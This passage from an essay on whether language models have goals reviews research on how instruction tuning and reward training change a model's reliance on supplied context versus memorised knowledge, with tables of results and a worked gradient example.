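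Text only partly reflects people's goals, however. Birhane and McGann (2024) argue in *Large Models of What?* that language is an activity people take part in, with gestures, tones, pauses and things left unsaid, and that its meaning arises where things matter to the people involved. A model trained on text can learn about a goal only as far as the goal affected what someone wrote.

A model may also learn which things usually go with which goals without learning to work out what matters in a new situation. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* cites a test of this in which Xu and colleagues changed the rules of the puzzle game Baba Is You to contradict familiar physics. Language models kept acting on the familiar rules.

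 This is what one would expect if models only reproduced traces, though a failure in one game doesn't show that they always do.

### What instruction tuning changes

The second premise may be less certain after post-training, which teaches a model to serve its users. If post-training gave the model the goal of answering from what the user provides, the model should rely on that material more, but post-trained models sometimes rely on it less.

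In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the context contradicts what a model learned in pre-training. During instruction tuning, the model's reliance on context first rose and then fell, while its scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. They trace the fall to training examples that include a passage even though the model can already answer without it.

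During training, a model might give a probability of 0.05 to an answer that appears only in the passage, and 0.6 to an answer it has partly memorized. The errors are 0.95 and 0.4, so the first example has more influence and attention to the passage grows. Later the probabilities might be 0.98 and 0.9. The errors are then 0.02 and 0.1, so most of the remaining training signal comes from the second example, where memory also helps, and attention can shift away from the passage.

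Goyal and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations by showing that reliance on context still fell when the tuning data shared no facts with the test, and when every tuning example included some context. Adding examples with deliberately altered facts helped only on tasks similar to those examples.

The effect depends on the tuning data. In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tuned models on instructions either with or without supporting passages. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B.

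| Measure | Tuned with passages | Tuned without passages |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on 11 tests that supply a passage | 61.5 | 57.7 |
| Share of written tokens for which the passage got the most attention | 60.6% | 23.6% |
| Share for which the model's own earlier output did | 31.7% | 51.1% |
| Similarity of hidden states with and without the passage | 0.55 | 0.83 |

The model tuned with passages did worse when it had to answer from memory. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), tuning the chatbot Vicuna-7B on tasks that depend on context made it more faithful to the context but lowered its instruction-following scores by 37.9%.

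The chat format can affect how a model uses context. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, ran needle-in-a-haystack tests on eight open models. Most did worse after instruction tuning, but they improved when the researchers removed the markers that separate the user's text from the model's reply. Llama-2-13B recalled 92.1% of the key words with the markers and 95.8% without them. The markers also reduced attention to the user's text in the attention head the researchers examined. Increasing that attention raised recall to 93.8%, so reduced attention probably explains part of the loss.

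A model may be right to rely less on its context when that context is false. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) gave base and instruction-tuned models false claims, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. Each claim was either a single sentence or a longer passage with invented supporting details. The table shows how often the models' answers followed the claim.

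| Model | Sentence, base | Sentence, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Tuning made the models much more sceptical of a claim made without details, but adding a few invented details removed most of that scepticism. This behaviour doesn't look like the result of a stable goal of either believing the user or telling the truth.

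Before and after tuning, largely the same heads determined whether the models used context or memory. Suppressing the five heads that most favoured context lowered the base models' rate of following a single false sentence by 31 to 83 percentage points, while ablating random heads in the later layers had almost no effect. Tuning mostly changed the balance between existing heads, which fits the earlier finding that base models have retrieval heads. A goal could still act through those heads, so the result doesn't show that tuned models have no goals.

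Context can also influence a model's answer when it is irrelevant to the question. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a study in which Cheng and colleagues tested six models on questions the models could answer from memory. When an unrelated passage came first, such as one on medieval poetry before a question about a film director, the models no longer gave the answer they had learned in more than 60% of cases.

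### Whether rewards supply goals

Training by reward seems more likely than instruction tuning to produce goals, because it favours whatever achieves an outcome. Suppose a model chooses among several strategies, and softmax turns a score for each strategy into its probability. The effect of a score on the average reward is

∂(average reward)/∂*s*(*k*) = *P*(*k*) × [reward(*k*) − average reward]

This has the same form as the rule for attention scores. If using the sentence about the key earns a reward of 1 and every other strategy earns 0, the gradient is 0.25 when the model uses that sentence half the time, about 0.01 when it does so once in a hundred attempts, and zero when it never does. Reward can therefore strengthen a model's use of relevant context only if the model already uses it in some of its own attempts, which is the point of the title *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*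 (2026).

Reward training doesn't always make models follow instructions. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* cites a finding by Jang and colleagues that reasoning models override explicit instructions in favour of familiar patterns.

Jaeger and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning improves behaviour by assessing outcomes, but deny that this gives an algorithm goals of its own, because someone else supplies the target. That can't be the whole objection, since no animal chose to feel hunger. The stronger point is that hunger helps keep the animal alive, whereas a model doesn't depend in the same way on the tasks it is rewarded for.

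Millière and Buckner warn against inferring a model's abilities from its training objective, and the same caution applies to its goals. A model's behaviour is better evidence of its goals than its reward is, since a model rewarded from outside may still have goals, and they may differ from the one its developers rewarded. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether models' outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them, and find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

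### Disputes about facts and about words

Some of these disagreements are about the meaning of "relevance". Both sides can accept that a model uses the sentence about the key because it improves the prediction, and still disagree about whether to call this tracking relevance. Whether a rewarded outcome counts as the model's "own" goal also depends partly on definitions. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that language models comfortably qualify as agents under theories that define the mind by how it processes information, but they reject those theories in favour of one that requires a system to maintain itself.

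Other disagreements are about facts. Researchers can test whether a model works out what matters to a character whose goals and circumstances are unlike anything in its training text. They can also test whether reward gives a model lasting priorities. For example, they could reward one copy of a model during training for making tea and another for clearing cupboards, then ask both to continue the same description of someone taking a cup from a shelf. If the first copy kept mentioning that the cup can hold tea and the second that the shelf is now bare, even in unfamiliar kitchens and with no instructions, reward would have changed what each copy treats as relevant. Jaeger and colleagues could still deny that this was agent relevance, because neither tea nor a bare shelf would benefit the model.
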